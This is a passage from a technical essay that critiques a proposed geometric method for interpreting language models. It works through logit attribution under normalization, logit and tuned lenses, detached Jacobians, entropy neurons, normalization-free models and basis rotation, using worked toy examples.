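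Machines A and B also show a weakness in the definition. As long as every input has 1 in its first dimension, "always add (0, 1)" matches machine B at every layer, so it counts as a perfectly faithful explanation of B even though it gets B's rule wrong. Gauderis and colleagues say that faithfulness is relative to the data, and they propose a stricter requirement, *compositional faithfulness*, that an explanation be detailed enough for us to reconstruct what each component does to within a chosen tolerance. This excludes descriptions that are true but uninformative, such as calling a layer "a mathematical function". Jonas and Kording mention a similar test for brains, under which we understand a region when we could replace it with a synthetic part that does the same job.

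Even the stricter requirement depends on which inputs we use to check it. If we test the reconstruction of machine B's layer only on inputs with 1 in the first dimension, the wrong rule passes again. Gauderis and colleagues recommend checking the requirement on data from interventions if we want an explanation that is faithful to the causes. Their framework is a theoretical proposal in a workshop paper, and the field hasn't adopted it as a standard, but it is consistent with the older philosophy on the main points. They also want explanations to be concise, which prevents the model from counting as its own explanation.

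These points give us a standard for judging claims like Wang's. Anyone who claims to explain an output should say which alternative they are contrasting it with. They should identify parts of the model and how those parts affect one another, in an account much shorter than the model itself. The account should also correctly predict what happens on inputs, and under changes to the model's internal values, that were not used to construct it. Probably no existing explanation of a large model's behaviour meets this standard in full, so it is more useful for measuring how much of it a claim meets than for passing or failing the claim.

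### When a description may be enough

Not everyone agrees with Kaplan and Craver that a model has to map onto a mechanism to explain anything. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, analyses a mathematical model that neuroscientists use in their explanations and argues that it doesn't fit Kaplan and Craver's framework. She thinks it is better described as a *minimal model* explanation, a type that the philosopher Robert Batterman identified. Minimal models explain why many systems with different parts behave alike by showing that the differences don't matter, so mapping each variable onto a part would defeat their purpose. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, draws on work in computational neuroscience to raise related difficulties for the mapping requirement.

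If these critics are right, an explanation of a language model could be entirely geometric and never mention an attention head. That counts in favour of the style of Wang's proposal. The work by Karagodin et al. on tokens as particles on a sphere seems a reasonable candidate for such an explanation, because it gives equations for how the particles move and draws general conclusions about when they cluster. It would explain a tendency that many transformers share, but not why one of them output "mat".

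But even on the dynamical view, a trajectory alone is not an explanation. As Gervais describes the debate, people who think dynamical models explain often hold that they do so by predicting a system's future states from regularities and its earlier conditions. This is close to Hempel and Oppenheim's account, and it depends on the regularities. A dynamical model of the solar system has an equation of motion that applies to any starting position, and a particular planet's path is one solution to it. In the toy example, "add (0, x₁)" is the equation of motion and the path from (1, 0) to (1, 1) is one solution. Wang provides the path, but the only equation of motion available for a real model is the model itself, with its billions of weights.

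The case for mere description is stronger when the aim is to monitor a model. A barometer doesn't explain the weather, but people rely on it to predict sunshine, and Craver accepts that a scientific model can be perfectly good for prediction while explaining nothing. Suppose an operator wants a warning when a chatbot is about to give dangerous advice. If some pattern in the normalized hidden state reliably precedes such advice, the operator can use it without knowing how the model produces the pattern or the advice. The s_d values take little compute, so they are worth trying. Nobody seems to have shown that they would do better than an ordinary linear probe, but that is an empirical question, and the philosophy of explanation gives no reason to rule it out.

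Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a similar distinction for scientists who use neural networks to study nature. If a network tracks a phenomenon reliably, we have reason to believe its predictions, but not to think that the phenomenon works the way the network does, and improving the network's accuracy doesn't change this. Likewise, a language model monitor's past successes support its next warning, but not a claim about the mechanism behind the model's behaviour.

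The difference matters when conditions change. Craver argues that an explanation, unlike a summary of past observations, shows why a regularity holds and therefore when it might break down. If the developer fine-tunes the chatbot or users phrase their requests differently, the pattern in the hidden state may stop preceding dangerous advice, or the advice may appear without the pattern. An operator who knew the mechanism might be able to predict whether the monitor would still work, while one who knows only the correlation has to collect new examples and test it again.

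## Checking what the decomposition adds up to

Before asking whether a decomposition explains an output, we should check that its parts add up to that output. On an open-weight model, a few lines of code can compute every dimension's contribution to a token's logit, sum them, and compare the total with the logit the model produced. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the formula is missing something.

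### The full formula for a logit

In a model with RMSNorm, three numbers stand between a dimension's normalized contribution, s_d = v_d / ‖v‖, and its effect on a logit. One is √n, because RMSNorm leaves a vector of that length and not of length 1. The other two are the gain g_d and the token's unembedding weight W_d,t. Adding up over all dimensions gives the logit:

u_t = Σ_d W_d,t · g_d · √n · v_d / ‖v‖

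The bare s_d leaves out all three factors. Multiplying it by the unembedding weight, as Wang suggests for questions about the output, still leaves out √n and the gain. Omitting √n keeps the ranking of the dimensions but shrinks every logit. In gpt-oss, where √n is about 54, a gap of 5.4 between two tokens' logits would shrink to 0.1, and odds of about 220 to 1 in favour of one token over the other would become 1.1 to 1. Omitting the gain is worse because the gain differs between dimensions, so leaving it out can change their ranking and even the predicted token.

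For LayerNorm, we also have to subtract the mean from v, both in the numerator and inside the length, and add the term Σ_d W_d,t · b_d for the bias. That term is the same on every input, so we can't attribute it to any value in the hidden state. Implementations of both rules also add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, and a careful check should include it.

### Comparing two tokens

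Because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, a dimension's contribution to a single token is not well defined.

In the toy model, the hidden state (1, −5, 7) gave "mat" a logit of 2.9 and "rug" a logit of 2.3. Suppose we subtract 3 from both tokens' weights for dimension 3. That dimension's value after the gain is 0.7, so both logits fall by 2.1, to 0.8 and 0.2. The probabilities are still 65% and 35%, and the two models' probabilities would match on every other input too. But dimension 3's contribution to "mat" has changed from 0.7 to −1.4, so no experiment on the models' probabilities could tell us whether the dimension pushes toward "mat" or away from it.

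The difference between two tokens' logits avoids this problem, because whatever we add to both sets of weights cancels:

u_a − u_b = Σ_d (W_d,a − W_d,b) · g_d · √n · s_d

Ferrando and colleagues describe the same subtraction for whole components and call it direct logit difference attribution. The total is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a lead of 0.6 makes "mat" about 1.8 times as likely as "rug".

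Redoing the comparison one factor at a time shows what the shortcuts cost.

| "mat" over "rug" | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference × s_d | 0.46 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.12 |
| The same × √3 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| The same × gain | 1.6 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

If we left out the gain, we would conclude that the model gives "rug" a higher logit than "mat", and that dimension 2 is the reason. To avoid choosing an alternative token, we could compare the logit for "mat" with the average logit over the vocabulary. That difference also stays the same when every logit shifts by the same amount. But it is still a contrast, and few people want to know why a token's logit is above average.

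### Angles, lengths and shared weights

Several of Wang's geometric readings hold only under conditions that many models don't meet.

Wang treats the product of a query and a key as the cosine similarity between two tokens. The product is a cosine only if the query and key both have length 1. Normalizing the hidden state doesn't guarantee that, because the layer then multiplies it by learned matrices that can change both lengths and angles. The standard attention formula, which Ferrando and colleagues set out, divides the product by a constant and normalizes neither vector. Suppose the query matrix swaps a hidden state's two coordinates and doubles them, while the key matrix leaves the state unchanged. The hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. But the first state's query is (0, 2), and its product with the second state's key is 2. Its product with the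 first state's own key is 0, although a vector's cosine with itself is 1. In a model that does normalize queries and keys, the product can be a cosine, but it measures the similarity between the query and the key, not between the two hidden states.

Wang also says that the embedding and unembedding matrices share one word space. In a model that uses a single matrix for both, the hidden state starts as the input token's own row, so the input token is the nearest token by angle at the bottom of the network. If the matrices are separate, as they seem to be in gpt-oss, the unembedding rows are learned separately, and the first hidden state may not be close to the input token's row. Even a shared matrix ties together only the two ends of the network, not the layers between them.

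The nearest token by angle also need not be the token that the model outputs. Take a normalized hidden state (0.6, 0.8) and two tokens with these unembedding rows:

| | Row | Cosine with the state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| Token B | (3, 0) | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The state points in exactly the same direction as token A's row, but greedy decoding outputs token B because B's row is longer. Wang's procedure rescales every row to length 1 before finding the nearest one, so it would return A.

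The output step can be correctly described as a search for the nearest token if the distance is adjusted. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, show that the unembedding matrix divides the space into one region per token according to this adjusted distance. With no output bias, each token's centre is at half its row, and the adjusted distance is the squared distance to that centre minus a quarter of the row's squared length. This gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for token A and 1.45 − 2.25 = −0.8 for token B. The token with the lowest value ranks first, so B leads by 0.8, exactly its lead in the scores. Ordinary nearest-neighbour search would be enough only if all the rows had the same length, and Ma and Wolfinger point out that they don't in practice.

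The row lengths may even carry meaning. Ma and Wolfinger used them to guess which of two concepts is broader, by checking whether one token's centre falls inside the other's region. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, this identified hierarchical relations with an accuracy of 73% for animals, 88% for plants and 72% for events, compared with about 51% for a random baseline. Accuracy was only 59% for words about cognition, and in the tiny Pythia-70M the method did worse than the baseline on those words. The evidence is patchy, but a method that rescales all the rows removes any such information before anyone can look for it.

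### Dividing the same total by component

Researchers had a similar calculation for logits, called *direct logit attribution*, long before Wang's proposal. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces it to the 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues. The last hidden state is the sum of everything the embedding, attention heads and feed-forward networks added, so we can pass each addition through the last steps separately and see how much it contributes to each logit. This splits the logit by the component that wrote to the stream, whereas Wang splits it by the coordinate that was written to.

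Suppose that in the toy model, the embedding supplied (2, 1, 3), attention added (−1, −2, 4) and the feed-forward network added (0, −4, 0). These sum to (1, −5, 7). The lead of "mat" over "rug" then breaks down as follows:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Attention | −1.6 | −0.4 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Feed-forward | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
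| Total | 1.6 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Wang's method yields the bottom row and direct logit attribution yields the right-hand column. Both are exact, but only the column shows that attention worked against "mat". Ferrando and colleagues describe finer divisions, such as the contribution of a single neuron, or of one earlier token through one attention head. An exact sum doesn't show that we have found the right parts, because many different sets of parts have one.

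These numbers also don't predict what happens when a part is removed. Every entry in the table uses the RMS of the complete hidden state, which is 5. If we remove attention's output, the state becomes (2, −3, 3) and its RMS falls to about 2.7, so normalization scales up the remaining contributions. The table lists attention's contribution as −2.0, but removing it raises the lead of "mat" by 4.2, from 0.6 to 4.8. Dimension 3 contributes nothing to the lead, yet setting it to zero raises the lead from 0.6 to about 1.0.

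In a real model, the discrepancy can be about as large. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared direct logit attribution with the effect of subtracting each attention head's output from the final hidden state and normalizing again. On 1,000 sequences in GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average effect, with a wide confidence interval of 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned the model to work without LayerNorm, and the error dropped to zero. The error was 58% in a control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place, so fine-tuning alone can't account for the improvement. The comparison covers only the direct path to the output and leaves out how later layers would react to a missing head.

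### Reading words from the middle of a model

Wang's other tool looks up the nearest token after every layer. It closely resembles the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to it, skipping the remaining layers. Unlike Wang's lookup, it keeps the lengths of the unembedding rows.

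The logit lens decodes a hidden state with the model's final normalization and unembedding, which is what the model itself does at the last layer. Applying it to earlier layers assumes that they use the same coordinates as the last one. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that nothing in the architecture supports this assumption. The final hidden state is a sum of the layers' outputs, but each output depends nonlinearly on the ones below it. If we add a vector to the stream at layer 10, the outputs of all later layers change too, in ways we can't work out from the sum. Lenses therefore have to be justified by their results, which are mixed. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* describes the logit lens's failure at middle layers as well documented.

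Belrose and colleagues proposed the *tuned lens* in 2023 to fix this. For every layer, they trained a matrix and an offset that convert the hidden state into the last layer's coordinates, so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses artificial sequences with known next-token probabilities. It also trains lenses to match these true probabilities rather than the model's output, but warns that such a lens may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't use.

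A readable word in the middle of a model is weak evidence that the model uses it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses the logit lens to check whether a model's hidden states contain the intermediate steps of a task. It treats a high score as evidence that the state aligns with the right answer, but not that later computation uses the state, which it tests with interventions. The same caution applies to a list of the tokens nearest to a trajectory.

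Some successors from 2025 and 2026 reduce the compute that trained lenses need. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) cites one, LoRA Lens, for individual attention heads in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and another for the residual stream of models of up to 32 billion. Ma and Wolfinger's Geometric Lens needs no training. It runs the hidden state through the model's remaining layers but makes the position attend only to itself, so no more context can enter. In tests on Phi-2 with questions about countries, its readings stayed stable once they reached the correct token, while the logit lens's readings still fluctuated over roughly the last eight layers. Stable readings aren't necessarily accurate, however, and Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge that there is no ground truth for what a hidden state means.

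The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts from derivatives. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output number changes when we nudge each input number. This lens uses the Jacobian of the final hidden states with respect to a middle one, averaged over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one fixed matrix J per layer:

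lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

The lens averages Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it is using that concept in that prompt. When Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens is limited to concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

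### An exact linear map for a single input

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) makes the opposite choice, giving up a matrix that works across prompts for one that reproduces the model's output on a single prompt almost perfectly. His decomposition covers every layer of the network, which makes it much stronger than Wang's and a good test of how much exactness matters.

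The method relies on the fact that each nonlinear step in many current models has the form A(x) · x, a multiplier that depends on the input, times the input itself. Golden runs the model once, records the multipliers and treats them as constants:

- In RMSNorm, he freezes the division by the RMS. What remains is multiplication by a fixed number.
- In the feed-forward networks, he freezes the nonlinear part of the activation function. Swish, for example, is x · sigmoid(x), and he freezes the sigmoid.
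- In attention, he freezes the weights after the softmax. The output is then a fixed weighted sum of the value vectors, which are linear in the hidden states.

With these terms frozen, every remaining step is linear, provided the layers have no bias terms, and a chain of linear steps is itself linear. The whole network reduces to one matrix J⁺ᵢ for each input token, and the vector from which the model predicts the next token is

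y = J⁺₀ · x₀ + J⁺₁ · x₁ + … + J⁺ₖ · xₖ

where the x's are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Golden calls this the *detached Jacobian*, after the software command that tells the program to ignore a term when it takes derivatives.

A single Swish unit shows why detaching is necessary. For an input of 2, the sigmoid is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The frozen multiplier gives 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, the exact output. The ordinary derivative is about 1.09, because the sigmoid is also rising, and 1.09 × 2 is 2.18. With RMSNorm, scaling up the input doesn't change the output, so (leaving aside the tiny constant) the ordinary Jacobian multiplied by the input gives zero, whatever the true output is. In Golden's plots for the full models, the ordinary Jacobian gives a result far from the real output, while the detached one matches it with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

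He demonstrates this on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and gives further examples from Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek model. For an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the computation takes about ten seconds. Each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, so the eight matrices contain about 75 million numbers, which together reproduce a single vector of 3,072 numbers.

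Golden therefore looks for the few directions that account for most of each matrix's effect. He converts the input directions into words with the embedding matrix and the output directions with the unembedding matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest input directions correspond to words including "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and the output directions to words including "most" and "first". He reports that others have no clear relation to the prompt.

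A different prompt needs new matrices because it produces different multipliers. In the Swish unit, an input of −2 has a sigmoid of about 0.12, so the true output is −0.24, but the old multiplier would give −1.76. In a transformer, the RMS values and attention weights change too. Golden stresses that transformers differ from some simpler networks that are linear within whole regions of inputs, where one matrix can serve many similar inputs. His matrices are accurate only at the exact point where he computed them, and they can be very different a short distance away.

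### What an exact match proves

A match to thirteen decimal places doesn't by itself show that the matrix has captured something about the model, because for any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix y · xᵀ / (x · x) turns x into y exactly. For instance, the matrix with rows (0.6, 1.2) and (0.8, 1.6) sends (1, 2) to (3, 4). We can write this matrix down knowing only the input and output, and it would work equally well if (3, 4) came from a lookup table or a calculation done by hand.

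Golden's matrices are more informative than this one because he builds them from multipliers that the model itself computed. The match confirms that he did the construction correctly and left out no term on that input. A failed match would have invalidated the method. Checking the logit formula in the same way can establish only the same things, so it would reveal a missing gain but not a poor choice of parts.

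Freezing can also hide what decided the output. Suppose a unit multiplies a number a by a gate that another number b opens or closes. If a is 2 and the gate is fully open, the output is 2. With the gate frozen open, the linear map is "1 times a" and b gets a weight of zero, even though the output would have been 0 if b had closed the gate. Similarly, frozen attention weights let us trace what moved from "pond" to "bank", but not why "bank" attended to "pond".

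Golden also used the matrices to steer models. He computed a matrix from a middle layer on the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model completes with "Bridge", and mixed its output into the model's hidden states on unrelated prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Gemma 3 12B invented a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". He calls these pilot results, and they come from one concept and one prompt in each of three models. But the steering could have failed even with a perfect reconstruction, so the results give evidence about the matrices beyond the reconstruction's match to thirteen decimal places.

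## Checking whether vector length can be ignored

Wang's formula discards the length of the hidden state because it assumes that length only keeps the numbers stable. This is right for what a single block computes in a pre-norm model, because the block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) goes a little further and describes the forward computation in these models as depending far more on direction than on scale. It finds that scale matters more in training, for the gradients that adjust the weights. But the block then adds its output to the residual stream itself, which has not been normalized.

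### How far an update turns the state

Wang's vector (2, 4, 5) and a vector ten times as long, (20, 40, 50), have the same normalized contributions, (0.298, 0.596, 0.745), so a block produces the same update for both. Suppose that update is (5, 0, 0).

| Before | After | New normalized contributions | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 5) | (7, 4, 5) | (0.738, 0.422, 0.527) | 30° |
| (20, 40, 50) | (25, 40, 50) | (0.364, 0.582, 0.727) | 4° |

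Dimension 1 starts as the smallest contribution in both vectors. After the update, it is the largest in the shorter vector but still the smallest in the longer one. Someone who kept only the normalized contributions would see two identical states receive identical updates and end up with different contributions.

The new direction is s + a / ‖v‖, rescaled to length 1, where s is the old direction, a is the update, and ‖v‖ is the length of the state before the update. In effect, the state's length divides every update that reaches it. Wang could repair the record by also storing the length of each hidden state, which would take almost no extra storage. But the length would then help explain why the state moved, and Wang could no longer say that length serves only stability.

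Baroni and colleagues report that the first token of a text typically has a hidden state close to ten times as long as those of other tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, the biggest jump comes in layer 3, where the length of this state rises from about 500 to 3,600.

Length also tends to grow with depth, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short argument why. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up on average, so the stream has a length of about √L after L layers. A later layer needs an output about that long to overwrite what is already there, so after 36 layers the output must be about six times as long as the first layer's. Real updates aren't independent, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the stream can grow roughly in proportion to the number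 of layers early in training, when the updates point in similar directions. In its experiments, the streams of standard models became up to 120 times as long as those of a redesigned "norm-agnostic" version.

Layers can compensate for a longer stream by producing longer outputs, and to some extent they do. But *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of the updates relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers. Someone reading only normalized contributions would see the stream's direction change less per layer there, but couldn't tell whether the layers were adding less or the stream had grown so long that the same update turned it less.

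### Changing the output without pushing any token

A different problem at the end of the model is that a dimension can change the output through the divisor that all dimensions share. Suppose the unembedding matrix uses only the first two dimensions, so that token A's logit is the normalized value of dimension 1 and token B's is that of dimension 2. Now suppose we add 4 to dimension 3, which neither logit uses directly.

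| Hidden state | Length | Normalized contributions | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 3.16 | (0.949, 0.316, 0) | 0.632 |
| (3, 1, 4) | 5.10 | (0.588, 0.196, 0.784) | 0.392 |

The table divides by the Euclidean length, as Wang does. With RMSNorm, both leads would be √3 times as large, and A's probability would fall from 75% to 66%.

Dimension 3 caused the whole change, yet its push on each token is zero. The pushes still add up to the correct lead of 0.392 because the lost confidence appears in the pushes from dimensions 1 and 2, whose values in the hidden state haven't changed.

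Wang could correctly reply that the output still depends only on direction, because adding 4 to dimension 3 changed the vector's direction. A state of (30, 10, 40) would give exactly the same lead as (3, 1, 4). The example is therefore an objection to reading a dimension's effect from its own push, not to ignoring the length of the final hidden state.

If there are no bias terms, changing the divisor multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Greedy decoding would still pick A, but random sampling would pick B more often.

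### Neurons that regulate confidence

Trained models contain neurons that act much like dimension 3. Researchers call them *entropy neurons* because changing their values changes the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the vocabulary. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

Researchers looked in the last feed-forward network of GPT-2 Small for neurons that had large output weights but affected all logits almost equally, so they seemed to do very little. But training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so weights that stayed this large were probably useful.

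Stolfo and colleagues suspected that entropy neurons worked through the final LayerNorm. To test this, they set a neuron to its average value and measured how much the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) changed. They did this once with LayerNorm recomputing its divisor, and once with the divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. Over 25,600 tokens of text, the two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly selected neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some of those six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

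In GPT-2 Small, hidden states have 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in that space to almost nothing. A neuron can therefore write a lot to the stream in those directions with little direct effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in them. This lengthens the hidden state, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and the differences between logits shrink. The toy example used a single coordinate as the unread direction for simplicity. In a real model, such a direction will generally mix many coordinates, so no single s_d would reveal it.

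The model seems to use these neurons to limit its confidence. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages, each repeated once. The model becomes very confident during the second copy because it can predict the next token by looking back at the first. When the researchers stopped this neuron from rising above its average value from the first copy, the output's entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident.

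They note that direct logit attribution could easily miss this mechanism. Wang's pushes would miss it too, because both methods treat the divisor as fixed.

Stolfo and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect goes through normalization in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. They also found neurons that regulate confidence directly, by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is. Vector length is therefore one of several ways to control confidence.

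Later work broadly supports the mechanism. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. About 0.4% of the dictionary's entries overlapped noticeably with the directions that the unembedding barely reads. Removing some of these entries changed the output's entropy far more than removing random ones did, and the change was much smaller when RMSNorm's scale was frozen. Removing others had a negligible effect on entropy, so a direction that the unembedding barely reads doesn't necessarily control confidence.

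In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons also affect which answer a model gives. Their prompts contradicted something the model had learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could give the learned answer, copy the false one, or say something else. In Phi-1.5, they set 12 entropy neurons, less than 0.2% of the neurons in the last layer, to their average values. On prompts where the model had originally given neither the learned answer nor the false one, it switched to the false one 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% when they did the same to random sets of neurons. Across all prompts, the share of answers that changed type was in the top 1% of the random sets for Phi-1.5, but only around the 91st and 92nd percentiles for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

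These shifts are small, but multiplying all the logits by one factor can't explain them, because the models answered by greedy decoding and such scaling can't change a greedy answer. Either the neurons also change some tokens' logits directly, or the model has fixed bias terms that the divisor doesn't rescale, which can change which token scores highest. Tighidet and colleagues also found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons, so the large weights that first drew attention to entropy neurons aren't essential.

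Entropy neurons also don't account for every difference in confidence. Models often become more or less confident when developers train them further to follow instructions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, before and after this training, and concluded that they can't explain the change in confidence.

### Models that run without normalization

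If models were interpretable because they divide by vector length, a model that skips this step should be harder to interpret. Researchers have built several models that allow this comparison.

The squashing function that Zhu used in place of normalization is called Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

The values α, β and γ are learned. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, the function turns (2, 4, 5) into about (0.76, 0.96, 0.99) and (20, 40, 50) into (1, 1, 1) to three decimal places. Length now affects the next block's input, and the proportions between dimensions also change. Two states with identical normalized contributions can therefore lead to different computations. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched for a better function of this type and reports that its choice, Derf, outperforms LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh in areas including vision, speech and DNA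 modelling. *SCALAR* (2025) takes Zhu's result to suggest that normalization might help mainly by squashing activations. Wang's formula describes division by a shared length, so it would not capture that benefit.

GPT-2 allows a closer comparison, because nearly the same model exists with and without LayerNorm. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, gradually removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small while training it on a further 500 million tokens. Baroni and colleagues then did the same for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, by replacing LayerNorm's standard deviation with a fixed average. They had to remove the LayerNorms one at a time, because removing them all at once damaged the model beyond repair. On a filtered set of text, the models without LayerNorm had a loss 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model of the same size. The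 largest model without LayerNorm failed badly on a few sequences outside that set.

Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. This gives Wang some support, since a model that does almost as well with a fixed divisor can't depend much on the exact length of each hidden state. However, with a fixed divisor, longer states produce larger logits. The hidden states of the fine-tuned models became more similar in length, and the first token's state lost its unusual size. Part of this came from a training penalty that encouraged similar lengths, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in experiments without the penalty.

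According to *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026), the final normalization also limits logit growth during training. With it, lengthening the last hidden state doesn't change the logits, so it doesn't reduce the loss. Without it, once the correct token has the highest logit, the model can reduce its loss just by scaling up all the logits, and they tend to keep growing. The paper prevents this by adding a penalty that holds the output to a fixed scale. This is the best evidence here for Wang's view that normalization is about stability, but it also means that the length of the last hidden state directly controls confidence in a model without a final normalization.

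For interpretability, the comparison counts against Wang. Heimersheim describes LayerNorm as a long-standing hindrance to mechanistic interpretability, and the toy example shows why. If the divisor were fixed, adding 4 to dimension 3 would leave A's lead over B unchanged, and each dimension's push would be its full effect on the logits. The same thing happened in GPT-2 Medium, where setting any of the three strongest entropy neurons to its average increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. In a control model that kept LayerNorm during the same amount of fine-tuning, the effect was weaker but did not disappear.

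Removing LayerNorm also made GPT-2 Medium overconfident. The average entropy of its output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons is only part of the reason.

As the previous section described, removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact. Baroni and colleagues also tested *attribution patching*, which uses derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing an internal value with one from another prompt. Its estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm, probably because the model still has other nonlinear steps.

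### Models that fix the length

Wang's best reply to the problem of unequal updates is nGPT, which rescales the hidden state to length 1 after every update. In nGPT, (2, 4, 5) and (20, 40, 50) can't be separate states, because both would become (0.298, 0.596, 0.745). The block's output also has length 1, so the same direction and the same output always produce the same new direction. The objection therefore doesn't apply to nGPT, and it mostly doesn't apply to the original 2017 transformer, which normalizes the stream itself after each addition. It still applies to most current language models, because they are pre-norm.

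nGPT still uses scale, though. Besides the multiplier on each token's logit, the model applies learned factors to its queries, its keys and the intermediate activations of its feed-forward networks. Loshchilov and Ginsburg explain that some activation functions lose their nonlinear behaviour unless their inputs are a suitable size. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the average logit multiplier kept growing, roughly logarithmically, through most of a 4-trillion-token training run. All these factors are constant after training, so an analyst can include them in the formula, like RMSNorm's gain.

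Even when the length is fixed, a dimension that doesn't directly contribute to any token's logit can still change the output. Suppose the state is (0.949, 0.316, 0), as in the earlier example, a block outputs (0, 0, 1), and the step size is 0.5. The state moves halfway to the block's output, reaching (0.474, 0.158, 0.5), and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.671, 0.224, 0.707). If both tokens' logit multipliers are 1, A's lead over B falls from 0.632 to 0.447, even though the block's output was zero in both of the dimensions used to compute their logits.

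A step of 0.5 is large. Loshchilov and colleagues started the step sizes at 0.05 and let training adjust them, but many small steps in the same direction would add up. Because the logit multipliers are the same for every prompt, an nGPT model can become more or less confident on a particular prompt only by changing the direction of its hidden state. Training might therefore produce something like entropy neurons in nGPT too. Nobody seems to have reported looking for them, but the experiment on GPT-2 Small could be repeated on nGPT. A researcher could set a neuron in the last feed-forward network to its average value, hold the divisor in the final rescaling fixed, and measure how much of the neuron's effect remained.

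## Checking whether single dimensions are meaningful units

Wang's s_d is a coordinate, so its value depends on the set of axes (the *basis*) as well as on the direction it describes. Wang uses the axes that come with the model's weights. To see how much depends on this choice, we can change the axes throughout a model while keeping everything it computes the same.

### Rotating a model

Wang's example vector, (2, 4, 5), has a length of about 6.708. A rotation turns a vector without changing its length, and this one turns (2, 4, 5) into (6.708, 0, 0):

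new x₁ = (2x₁ + 4x₂ + 5x₃) / 6.708

new x₂ = (2x₁ − x₂) / 2.236

new x₃ = (x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃) / 3

Suppose token A's unembedding weights are (0, 0, 2) and token B's are (3, 0, 0). If we rotate the weights too, they become (1.49, 0, −1.33) and (0.89, 2.68, 1), and both logits stay the same.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions s_d, original | 0.298 | 0.596 | 0.745 | |
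| Contributions s_d, rotated | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
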